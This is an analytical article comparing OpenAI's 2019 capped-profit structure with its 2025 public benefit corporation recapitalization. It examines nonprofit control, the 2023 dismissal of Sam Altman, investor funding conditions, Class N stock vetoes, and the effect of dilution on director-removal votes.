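# OpenAI's safeguards against commercial capture: the 2019 capped-profit structure and the 2025 recapitalization compared

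## What were OpenAI's 2019 and 2025 structures?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Since 2019 it has consisted of that charity ("the nonprofit") and a for-profit business that the nonprofit controls. Their shared stated purpose ("the mission") is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

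Two successive legal structures have joined OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. The first began in March 2019 and capped what investors and employees could earn. The second replaced it on 28 October 2025, when the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. Under both, OpenAI accepted rules meant to prevent commercial capture, in which the company's decisions come to serve investors, managers or partners where this conflicts with the mission.

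### Why a charity that needs billions is exposed

OpenAI, Inc. incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a charitable nonprofit corporation. Such a corporation has no owners, may not pay out profits, and must use its assets for its stated purpose. Because it has no shareholders to hold its directors to account, that job falls largely to a public official. In Delaware, this is the attorney general, who represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

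The founders chose this form because they wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and they expected donations to pay for it. OpenAI (2024) recounted in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that the donations came to $137 million in cash, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Research then became more expensive. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, more than seventy times what donors had given in cash.

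Investors can supply such sums, but unlike donors, who usually have no claim on the money once they give it, they have a claim on profits and can attach conditions to the next payment. Employees who hold shares grow richer as the company's value rises, and a partner that supplies the computers is hard to replace. These pressures can pull decisions away from the mission even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, if further safety tests would delay a profitable product by six months, the mission may favour the delay, but nearly everyone with a financial stake would lose by it.

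OpenAI realized early in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a timeline the company published during its litigation with Musk, a co-founder. By that account, OpenAI and Musk agreed that summer that a for-profit was the next step, and OpenAI then rejected Musk's demand for majority equity and absolute control. Musk left the nonprofit's board in February 2018.

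### The 2019 structure

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced its solution in a post titled *OpenAI LP*. It had set up a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits. The form suited OpenAI because limited partners can hold a large claim on the profits without gaining any right to manage the business.

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., and its board of directors were at the top of the 2019 structure. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP, L.L.C., through which it acted as general partner of OpenAI LP, although the 2019 investor paperwork defined the general partner as the nonprofit itself. OpenAI LP was the business and employed most of the staff. Its limited partners were its employees and investors, including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board.

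The nonprofit also had a financial claim on the business, which OpenAI's lawyers described in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to the California attorney general. In 2019 the nonprofit transferred assets to the business and in return received a capped stake equal to the assets' fair market value, based on an independent valuation. It also kept a right to whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps.

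OpenAI explained in the announcement that it needed to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and wanted to offer employees something like start-up equity. It said it knew of no existing legal form that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. The business then had around 100 employees and was focused on new technology, "not commercial products".

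Four restraints came with the investors' money:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the business.
- The duty to the mission came before returns.
- Where money and mission might conflict, only directors without a financial stake could vote.
- Returns had a ceiling, and the excess belonged to the nonprofit.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, described another safeguard in testimony to Congress in May 2023, when he said that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. In 2019, OpenAI had committed itself "legally and personally" to the mission but warned that it might update how it implemented the structure "as the world changes".

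The first update was a change of legal form, from limited partnership to limited liability company (LLC). An LLC has members instead of limited partners and can have a manager instead of a general partner. Its members set most of the rules in a contract called the operating agreement. OpenAI Global, LLC was formed on 28 December 2022, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). OpenAI LP became OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023, if KidzSearch's *OpenAI corporate structure*, a wiki page that quotes company filings, is correct. The group had grown complicated by February 2024, when Musk's first lawsuit against it, the *Complaint* (2024), named seven entities besides the nonprofit.

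The mission still took priority over profit after OpenAI changed its structure. The company agreement of Aestas (2023), an LLC whose members depended on cash flow from OpenAI Global, opens with a boxed warning that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, that the company might never make a profit, and that it may reinvest all of its cash in research without owing the members anything.

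### How the 2019 structure ended

In 2019 the business raised over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. It built its first product in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in 2022. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him after nearly all employees backed him.

News spread in autumn 2024 that OpenAI planned to restructure again, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The business would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a fair valuation and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The plan gave the nonprofit no continuing role in directing the company.

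The plan quickly drew objections. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, spoke of "red flags" and feared that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the business free to become a "normal company", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned the California attorney general, Rob Bonta. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter published that month by legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, argued mainly that the plan would weaken enforcement of OpenAI's duty to the public. Under the 2019 structure, the letter said, two attorneys general could enforce the duty that the directors in charge of the technology owed to the public. Under the plan, only shareholders could sue over the balance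 between profit and public benefit, and they have a financial reason to favour profit.

OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan on 5 May 2025. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control and that the business would still become a public benefit corporation. The company credited "civic leaders" and a constructive dialogue with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice said the reversal followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

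Much was still undecided in May, when Not For Private Gain objected in a second letter that directors of a public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the new company's certificate of incorporation. After months of negotiation, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California, dated 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware issued a statement of no objection and the new structure took effect.

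Musk filed a second lawsuit in 2024, this time in federal court, and it continued after the restructuring. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury cleared OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching the nonprofit's charitable trust (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk said he would appeal.

### The 2025 structure

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who run the business in the interest of the corporation and its stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also for-profit, but Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. For OpenAI Group PBC, that public benefit is OpenAI's mission.

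The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, is still at the top of the structure, but it no longer manages the business as a general partner or manager would. Its Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), who run the business. Investors, employees and the nonprofit all own stock with no cap on its value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the nonprofit held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold.

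| | 2019 structure | 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | OpenAI, Inc.; no owners | The same corporation, renamed the OpenAI Foundation; no owners |
| Means of control | OpenAI GP, L.L.C., wholly owned by the nonprofit, as general partner and later manager | Class N stock, held by the nonprofit |
| Business | OpenAI LP, later OpenAI OpCo, LLC and OpenAI Global, LLC | OpenAI Group PBC |
| Who directs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board, whose members the nonprofit appoints |
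| Who shares in the profits | Investors and employees up to their caps; the nonprofit up to a cap and then everything left over | Nonprofit 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47%, none of them capped |
| Governing documents | Partnership agreement, then LLC operating agreements | Certificate of incorporation, bylaws and the 2025 agreements with California and Delaware |

Unlike the 2019 structure, the 2025 structure needs a second board, for the PBC. The two boards have almost the same members. At closing, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and attends PBC board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Another of the nonprofit's directors was to leave the PBC's board within a year.

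### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI changed its structure in 2025 mainly to raise money. Altman wrote in a May 2025 letter that making OpenAI's services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. OpenAI had argued in December 2024 that investors providing capital on that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the existing structure.

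Altman also wrote that the capped-profit design "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He seems to reason that a lone developer of AGI might collect an enormous share of the world's income, so a rule for profits above the cap would matter a great deal, whereas competition would keep any one company's profits closer to normal. This is a reasonable point about the cap if the premise about competition holds, but it gives no reason to change the nonprofit's powers over the business.

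OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would gain. Its old right to leftover profits would have paid out only if the business became hugely profitable. Taylor (2025), the chair of the nonprofit's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit has committed $25 billion to work on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

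In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that under the 2019 structure its board could not "directly consider the interests" of the investors whose money the mission needed. OpenAI listed this restriction as a defect, but its critics saw it as the purpose of the structure.

### The critics and their baselines

The most detailed public comparison comes from those critics. In November 2025 four members of the group (Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI) signed Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Its table sets the 2019 structure, the December 2024 plan and the final outcome side by side on eight points:

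- priority of the mission over profit
- control by the nonprofit
- oversight by the attorneys general
- a majority of independent directors
- governance of AGI
- the promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI and assist it
- the nonprofit's financial stake
- philanthropy

The authors called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still "inherently contrary" to the mission. These judgements are compatible because one compares the outcome with the plan and the other with the mission. Their statement is mostly about the first comparison, which shows what the attorneys general won back from a plan that never took effect. The outcome compares less favourably with the 2019 structure on several points. The authors had campaigned against the restructuring, but they cite the certificate and the 2025 agreements by paragraph,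 so anyone can check their assessments. Their financial figures for the earlier periods are less reliable. The figure of about 2% for the nonprofit's old stake comes from 2023 press reports and leaves out its right to profits above the caps.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit's formal powers. If that is right, the 2019 structure had already failed in practice, and the 2025 structure removed less protection than the documents suggest.

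### Which documents are public

The 2025 structure is better documented than the 2019 one. The PBC's 30-page certificate of incorporation, which Delaware approved on 28 October 2025 (Donovan, *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*), is public, as are the Delaware statement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). For the 2019 structure, the public has the original announcement, with images of a few clauses from the investor paperwork, and the Aestas agreement. OpenAI Global's operating agreement, the most important contract in the later years, is only partly public, mainly through passages that OpenAI and its critics have quoted.

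Gaps in the public record limit the comparison. The Safety and Security Committee takes its powers from a written consent of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024. The California memorandum quotes one phrase of that consent, and Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to release the text in November 2025. A separate contract is to give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions. OpenAI must send the contract to the California attorney general, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it. OpenAI has also disclosed the warrant's general trigger and fifteen-year term, but not how many shares the nonprofit would receive. Not For Private Gain noted that the details of the old profit caps are also missing, so outsiders cannot work out what the nonprofit gave up in exchange for its 26% stake.

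## How much say over the business did the nonprofit keep?

Until October 2025, the nonprofit could make OpenAI's business decisions itself. Since then, it chooses, and can replace, the directors who make those decisions. OpenAI describes both arrangements as nonprofit control, but the nonprofit can now do much less on its own authority.

### Managing a company and choosing its directors

A general partner can sign contracts, set budgets, launch or withdraw products, and hire and dismiss executives without asking the limited partners, unless the partnership agreement restricts it. An operating agreement can give the manager of an LLC the same powers, so the nonprofit's position did not have to change when OpenAI moved from a partnership to an LLC. In 2023 OpenAI's website described OpenAI GP, the entity through which the nonprofit acted, as having "the power to control and govern the for-profit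 subsidiary". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted that line in its second letter to the attorneys general.

The nonprofit's directors left the day-to-day running of OpenAI to the executives, but they could take back decisions they had delegated. OpenAI Global's unpublished operating agreement lists all the manager's powers and may contain limits that outsiders do not know about. The board could certainly dismiss the chief executive, because it did so in 2023.

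A corporation's shareholders control the business less directly. In *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), a dispute over whether a shareholder of one company could inspect the books of another in which the first held a large stake, the Delaware Supreme Court drew on the legal scholar Deborah DeMott to say that shareholders' control "is often latent and indirect in form". Shareholders can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions that the directors propose. Even a majority of the votes does not by itself give a shareholder active control.

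The court was describing ordinary stockholders, and the nonprofit has more rights than they do. It has the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, no matter how much of the company it owns. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. It can also veto certain fundamental changes, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. These rights do not amount to a general power to give the PBC orders.

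The memorandum with the California Attorney General contains one narrow exception. The PBC must supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what that includes, the nonprofit's board decides. This could matter a good deal to the nonprofit's own work, but it doesn't give the board a say over what the PBC sells.

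OpenAI could have become a PBC and kept the nonprofit in direct control. Delaware allows a corporation to write special rules about its management into its certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI could also have granted the nonprofit powers by contract. Not For Private Gain asked in May 2025 for the nonprofit to keep at least the powers it held under the operating agreement, and called the power to fire the PBC's executives and directors the most fundamental of these. The nonprofit got the power over directors, but the California memorandum contains no matching power over executives.

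### Cancelling a profitable product

Suppose OpenAI sells its best model only to a few large banks, at a very high price. Most of the nonprofit's directors conclude that this harms the mission because too few people benefit from the AI. They want to cancel the product.

Under the 2019 structure, they would have proceeded as follows:

1. The nonprofit's board votes. Because investors stand to lose money, only directors without a financial stake take part.
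2. Acting through OpenAI GP, the board instructs the executives to withdraw the product.
3. If the chief executive refuses, the board dismisses him and appoints someone who will comply.
4. Investors have no vote. They can complain or sue, but they accepted in writing that the mission comes first.

Under the 2025 structure, the route is longer:

1. The nonprofit's board votes that the product harms the mission. Its vote does not bind the PBC, so it asks the PBC's board to withdraw the product.
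2. The PBC's board decides, and it must weigh the mission against stockholders' interests, among others.
3. If the PBC's board refuses, the nonprofit can remove directors and appoint others.
4. The new directors consider the question again, under the same legal duty as the people they replaced.
5. If they order the withdrawal and the chief executive resists, the PBC's board has to dismiss him, which reportedly takes two thirds of its non-employee directors.

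Not For Private Gain argues that there is a serious weakness at the fourth step. New directors chosen by the nonprofit would face the same facts and the same legal duty, so they might have to make the same choice, even knowing that the nonprofit could fire them for it too.

This is right about the duty but probably too pessimistic about the outcome. Delaware law protects a PBC director's balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Directors who believed the bank product was bad for the mission could usually cancel it legally. The nonprofit therefore influences these decisions mainly by choosing directors whose judgement it trusts. It cannot oblige them to put the mission first on an ordinary commercial question, and it may learn how they weigh the mission only after appointing them.

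The threat of removal could also settle the matter earlier, since few directors would want a public fight with the body that appointed them. And because the two boards have nearly the same members, the directors who object to the product could vote against it at a PBC meeting. There they would vote as PBC directors, with duties to stockholders that they did not have as nonprofit directors.

In a dispute about safety, the nonprofit's safety committee could act without replacing anyone. The longer route of replacing people applies to the many decisions that affect the mission but do not count as safety or security, such as pricing, advertising and the choice of partners.

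### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board used its full power under the 2019 structure in November 2023. Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six, according to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

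The directors needed nobody else's consent to remove Altman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did, according to Fortune (2023). Investors had no way to remove the directors. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing. According to OpenAI's summary, it concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

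The board's decision to remove Altman lasted four days. The board first made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She tried to rehire Altman, along with Brockman, who had resigned, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men, Fortune reported. Sutskever was among those who signed. Murati was the first to sign, although she had raised concerns about Altman's management with the board, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

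Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and the employees' letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to follow. Nadella also publicly called for changes in OpenAI's governance. By 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

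Altman had told Bloomberg that June, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After the crisis, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quoted the reply of Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk: "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". The board did formally fire him, and no court or investor overturned its decision. But it could not keep the company running when the staff were ready to leave together for a partner with the computers and money to employ them.

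Many of those employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They held equity, and their planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, depended on the company surviving. A charter or partnership agreement can do little about this route to commercial capture. Loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision surely mattered too, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

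Altman's dismissal was a poor test of the mission against money. The board accused him of a lack of candour but did not publicly identify a decision in which he had put profit first. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a later review found a breakdown in trust. In its summary of the review, OpenAI ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause. Others believe that the mission was involved. The New York Times reported at the time that Sutskever worried about Altman bringing technology to market too quickly. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, three witnesses, including a former director who had voted for the dismissal, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

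The board may also have used its power badly. Some testimony at the trial blamed poor legal advice, while experts interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The board might have prevailed if it had prepared a successor, warned Microsoft and explained its reasons to the staff. I don't think one badly handled attempt shows that the power was worthless, but the board could do much less in practice than it was legally entitled to do.

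In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) study firms that raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They argue that these guardians can do too much, harming both investors and their own mission, as well as too little by giving way to commercial pressure, which is what critics usually fear. They point out that OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, that most of them lost their seats, and that the researchers who seemed most concerned with safety eventually left, some to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

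Their account of the immediate damage is convincing. The link to the later departures is weaker, because researchers left over a long period and some gave other reasons, including disputes about resources for safety work. The parallel with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company whose independent directors fought its owner, Unilever, over sales in Israel, adds only one more case.

### The two-thirds rule for dismissing the chief executive

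The nonprofit did not immediately lose its legal power after the crisis. Zeff's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* noted that guidelines OpenAI released afterwards confirmed that the board could overrule Altman's decisions. The restructuring plan of December 2024 would have removed that power. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), a "big part" of Altman's original plan was to make the company independent of the board that had fired him, although almost all of that board's members had changed by then.

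OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, but the power to dismiss the chief executive still moved from the nonprofit's board to the PBC's. According to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, bylaws adopted in October 2025 also changed the vote required, from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board to two thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. The public account of this is second-hand. It comes from *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), in which the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks summarizes Schizer's analysis, which Musk's side released during the trial.

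The newsletter adds that Altman would need the support of only two other directors to stay, on a board with seven voting members, but this does not fit the rule as stated. Altman is an employee, so he would not vote. If he is the only employee among the seven, six directors vote, four votes dismiss him, and he needs three allies. Two allies would be enough if all seven voted, because two thirds would then mean five votes.

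With six non-employee directors voting, a two-thirds vote and a simple majority would both require four votes. Two more people had joined both boards by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If nobody has left, eight non-employee directors now vote. Removing Altman would then require six votes, compared with five under a simple majority, so he would need three allies to stay in office instead of four.

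Excluding employees from the vote has the opposite effect. In 2023 the three outside directors needed Sutskever's vote to reach a majority of the six-member board. Under the new rule, only those three would have voted, and because all three wanted Altman gone, they would have met the two-thirds requirement to remove him.

Shopifreaks also cites a 2024 count by ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, in which just over a third of S&P 500 companies used supermajority rules. The comparison is loose because such rules usually govern shareholder votes on matters like mergers and bylaws. A rule that makes it harder for directors to dismiss the chief executive protects him more directly.

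Moving the power to dismiss the chief executive to the PBC's board probably matters more than raising the threshold to two thirds. The nonprofit's directors can no longer dismiss him when acting as the nonprofit's board. If the PBC's board won't do it, they have to replace enough PBC directors to produce a two-thirds vote. If a simple majority of the nonprofit's board can make those removals, the new rule would slow a determined majority without stopping it. But that majority would first have to remove its own colleagues from the PBC's board, and Altman would have time to rally staff and investors, as he did in 2023.

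### Did the nonprofit lose much in practice?

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found the new arrangement in many ways "largely consistent with the status quo", since the nonprofit still technically controls the company. It also noted that the directors "largely defer to Altman". If so, it makes little difference whether the same people approve his plans as managers of the business or as directors of the PBC.

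The nonprofit appears to have made little use of its power to manage OpenAI while it had it. Toner said in 2024 that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board that learns of its company's most important product this way is not managing the company in any ordinary sense, even if the partnership agreement allows it to. Public Citizen's claim that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since November 2023 is consistent with this. So is Olson's opinion, in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026), that the new directors are pressing harder for investor returns and that there is "little chance of another dramatic termination".

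Not For Private Gain nevertheless called the change from management-level control to the power to appoint directors "a significant downgrade". The group believed that management-level control and the company's contractual duty to put the mission first had together made the mission enforceable. The power to appoint directors is less reliable because it depends on the nonprofit's own directors being loyal mainly to the mission. If they are loyal mainly to the PBC, the group argued, the power would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

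The crisis of 2023 weakens this argument, but only for decisions that would drive away the staff. Few employees would resign because the nonprofit turned down one contract, delayed a product by six months or cut an advertising budget. On decisions of this size, a manager could have expected the company to follow orders. The nonprofit now has to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them, and replacing a board over an advertising budget would be absurd. I think the nonprofit lost the most say over these ordinary decisions, which add up over the years. This loss is also the hardest to assess, because board decisions of this kind rarely become public.

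What a future nonprofit board could do with its remaining powers depends partly on its members and staff. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led the US government's centre for testing AI models, announced he was joining the nonprofit's board. He did not join the PBC's board, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), so he will judge the company without owing duties to its stockholders. But Not For Private Gain reported that month that the nonprofit still had no chief executive of its own, and found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations.

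## Could investors or managers take the nonprofit's control away?

As far as the public record shows, investors had no legal way to take control from the nonprofit under the 2019 structure, and they have only a limited one now. The greater danger has come from the nonprofit's own board, which proposed giving up control in December 2024, two months after investors had invested on terms that would penalise OpenAI for keeping its structure.

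### Who could change the 2019 agreement?

The nonprofit managed OpenAI's business under a contract, so its control depended on who could amend that contract. An LLC's operating agreement normally specifies who may change it. If it doesn't, Delaware law requires the approval of every member. The passages of OpenAI Global's agreement that OpenAI and its critics have quoted don't show who could amend it. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025, the same agreement also modified directors' usual duties so that the mission came first. Anyone with the power to amend the agreement could therefore have weakened both the nonprofit's control and the mission's priority.

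Investors probably could not take the nonprofit's control away. A later statement by Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that some investors were considering a lawsuit after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. They probably would not have needed to sue if they could have amended the agreement or replaced the manager.

### Conditions attached to new money

Investors could still put pressure on the nonprofit when OpenAI needed more capital. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, which would reportedly turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. Its 2025 round reportedly carried a similar condition. According to Obsolete's May 2025 article *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the two rounds could claw back a total of $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI had not ended nonprofit control by certain deadlines,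 which implies $20 billion for the 2025 round. OpenAI has not published the terms of either round.

These conditions gave investors no vote on who controlled OpenAI, but they made it expensive for the nonprofit to stay in charge. Investors could ask for their money back, as lenders can but stockholders normally cannot. A board that refused to convert would have had to repay about twice what Microsoft had invested as of the end of 2023, or persuade the investors to waive their rights. The directors also believed that the mission needed a well-funded business, so they could have given up control sincerely thinking that this served the mission.

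Investors may not have been the first to want the change. News of a plan to remove the nonprofit board's control broke in September 2024, before the $6.6 billion round closed, and according to Transformer, Altman was also planning to take billions in equity. So the executives who negotiated with investors seem to have wanted much the same outcome. If so, the conditions would have strengthened both the investors' and the executives' positions with OpenAI's board.

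OpenAI's lawyers described the May 2025 reversal as the nonprofit board's own decision, but the two attorneys general had pressed for it, and either could have blocked the restructuring, according to Obsolete. The 2019 structure's documents had not prevented the board from proposing to end nonprofit control, so public officials had to intervene.

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what would happen to the $26.6 billion. Obsolete predicted that investors would give up their claim in exchange for the removal of the profit caps. OpenAI did remove the caps, and investors put in far more money the following year, although no published agreement confirms the exchange. If the prediction was right, investors cared more about unlimited returns than about freeing the company from the nonprofit. That would be mildly reassuring about the future of nonprofit control, but it would also mean that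 OpenAI gave up the caps, another safeguard, to keep that control.

### Class N stock

The nonprofit's Class N stock is separate from its ordinary shares, which give it a claim on the PBC's value. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit can appoint and remove the PBC's directors as long as it holds the Class N stock.

The Class N stock probably consists of a single share. Bracy and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, refer to "a special share", and *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* puts the number of authorised common shares at 17,870,000,001. OpenAI can issue billions of ordinary shares without weakening the appointment right.

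Paragraph 7 of the memorandum adds a list of vetoes. While the nonprofit holds Class N stock, the PBC needs its prior written approval to:

1. amend the PBC's corporate governance guidelines
2. amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission
3. agree to or complete a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in investment contracts usually covers mergers and takeovers
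4. issue more Class N stock
5. create or issue other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B stock
6. change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately and adversely affects the rights of the Class N holder

The last three vetoes protect the appointment right. Without them, the PBC could create a rival class of voting stock or rewrite its certificate so that Class N stock no longer gave control. Not For Private Gain called the approval rights "robust". In September 2026, the group knew of no sign that the PBC had taken any of the six steps without approval.

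The list does not include a stock-market listing. The PBC can also raise money by selling ordinary shares without the nonprofit's approval, as long as the new shares carry no vote in the election of directors. The nonprofit's protection against an unwise listing, as against most other business decisions, is its power to replace the PBC's directors.

The exception for Class B stock is harder to interpret. Paragraph 7 lets the PBC authorise more Class B shares, or issue them to pay for an acquisition, without the nonprofit's approval. This exception would probably be unnecessary unless Class B shares carried some kind of vote on the election of directors. Under the memorandum, however, only the nonprofit can appoint directors.

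One possible explanation is Delaware's default rule on removing directors, which gives that power to holders of stock "entitled to vote at an election of directors". OpenAI may have given Class B holders a voting right in this technical sense so they could vote on removals. The memorandum does not define Class B stock, so this depends on the certificate. If the explanation is correct, the PBC could issue Class B shares to buy a company, which would reduce the nonprofit's share of any removal vote, without asking the nonprofit.

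### Removing directors by a stockholder vote

Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, citing the certificate, reports that the PBC's stockholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than one third of the directors in any twelve months. Investors had no comparable power over the nonprofit's directors under the 2019 structure, so this part of the protection is now weaker.

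How much weaker depends on whether the nonprofit's ordinary shares count in the vote. Not For Private Gain assumes they do, but does not specify whether two thirds means two thirds of all shares or only of the votes cast. Suppose every share has one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal. If the rule refers to all shares, the removal needs 66.7% of them, which is about 90% of the 74% that the other stockholders hold.

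If only votes cast count, removal is easier when some stockholders don't vote, because supporters need only twice as many votes as opponents. If the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal and nobody else does, supporters need 52% of the stock, or about 70% of the stock the nonprofit doesn't hold.

| Nonprofit's share of the vote | Other stock needed under a rule of two thirds of all shares | Lowest amount of other stock needed under a rule of two thirds of votes cast |
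|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | 70% |
| 22% | 85% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% | 22% |
| None | 67% | No fixed minimum |

If the rule refers to all shares, removing a director at closing over the nonprofit's objection would have required the support of Microsoft, which held 27%, and of holders of roughly 84% of the stock not owned by Microsoft or the nonprofit. Many of those other holders were employees, who might have had their own reasons to support or oppose a particular director.

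If stockholders won such a vote, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. The PBC's board had nine members in September 2026, so stockholders could remove only three within twelve months. They could remove three more after the year passed, but the nonprofit would appoint those successors too. OpenAI says the nonprofit can replace directors at any time.

*Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that stockholders could use their power against directors who seem too attached to the mission. That power could discourage an individual director from opposing a very profitable plan, but the threat is remote for now because the required majority is so large. It would become more serious if the nonprofit's stake shrank greatly, especially if the rule counts only votes cast.

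### What happens when the nonprofit's stake shrinks

When a company issues new shares, existing stockholders own a smaller percentage of it unless they buy new shares too. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain calculated that the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% if the company issued new shares for the whole amount.

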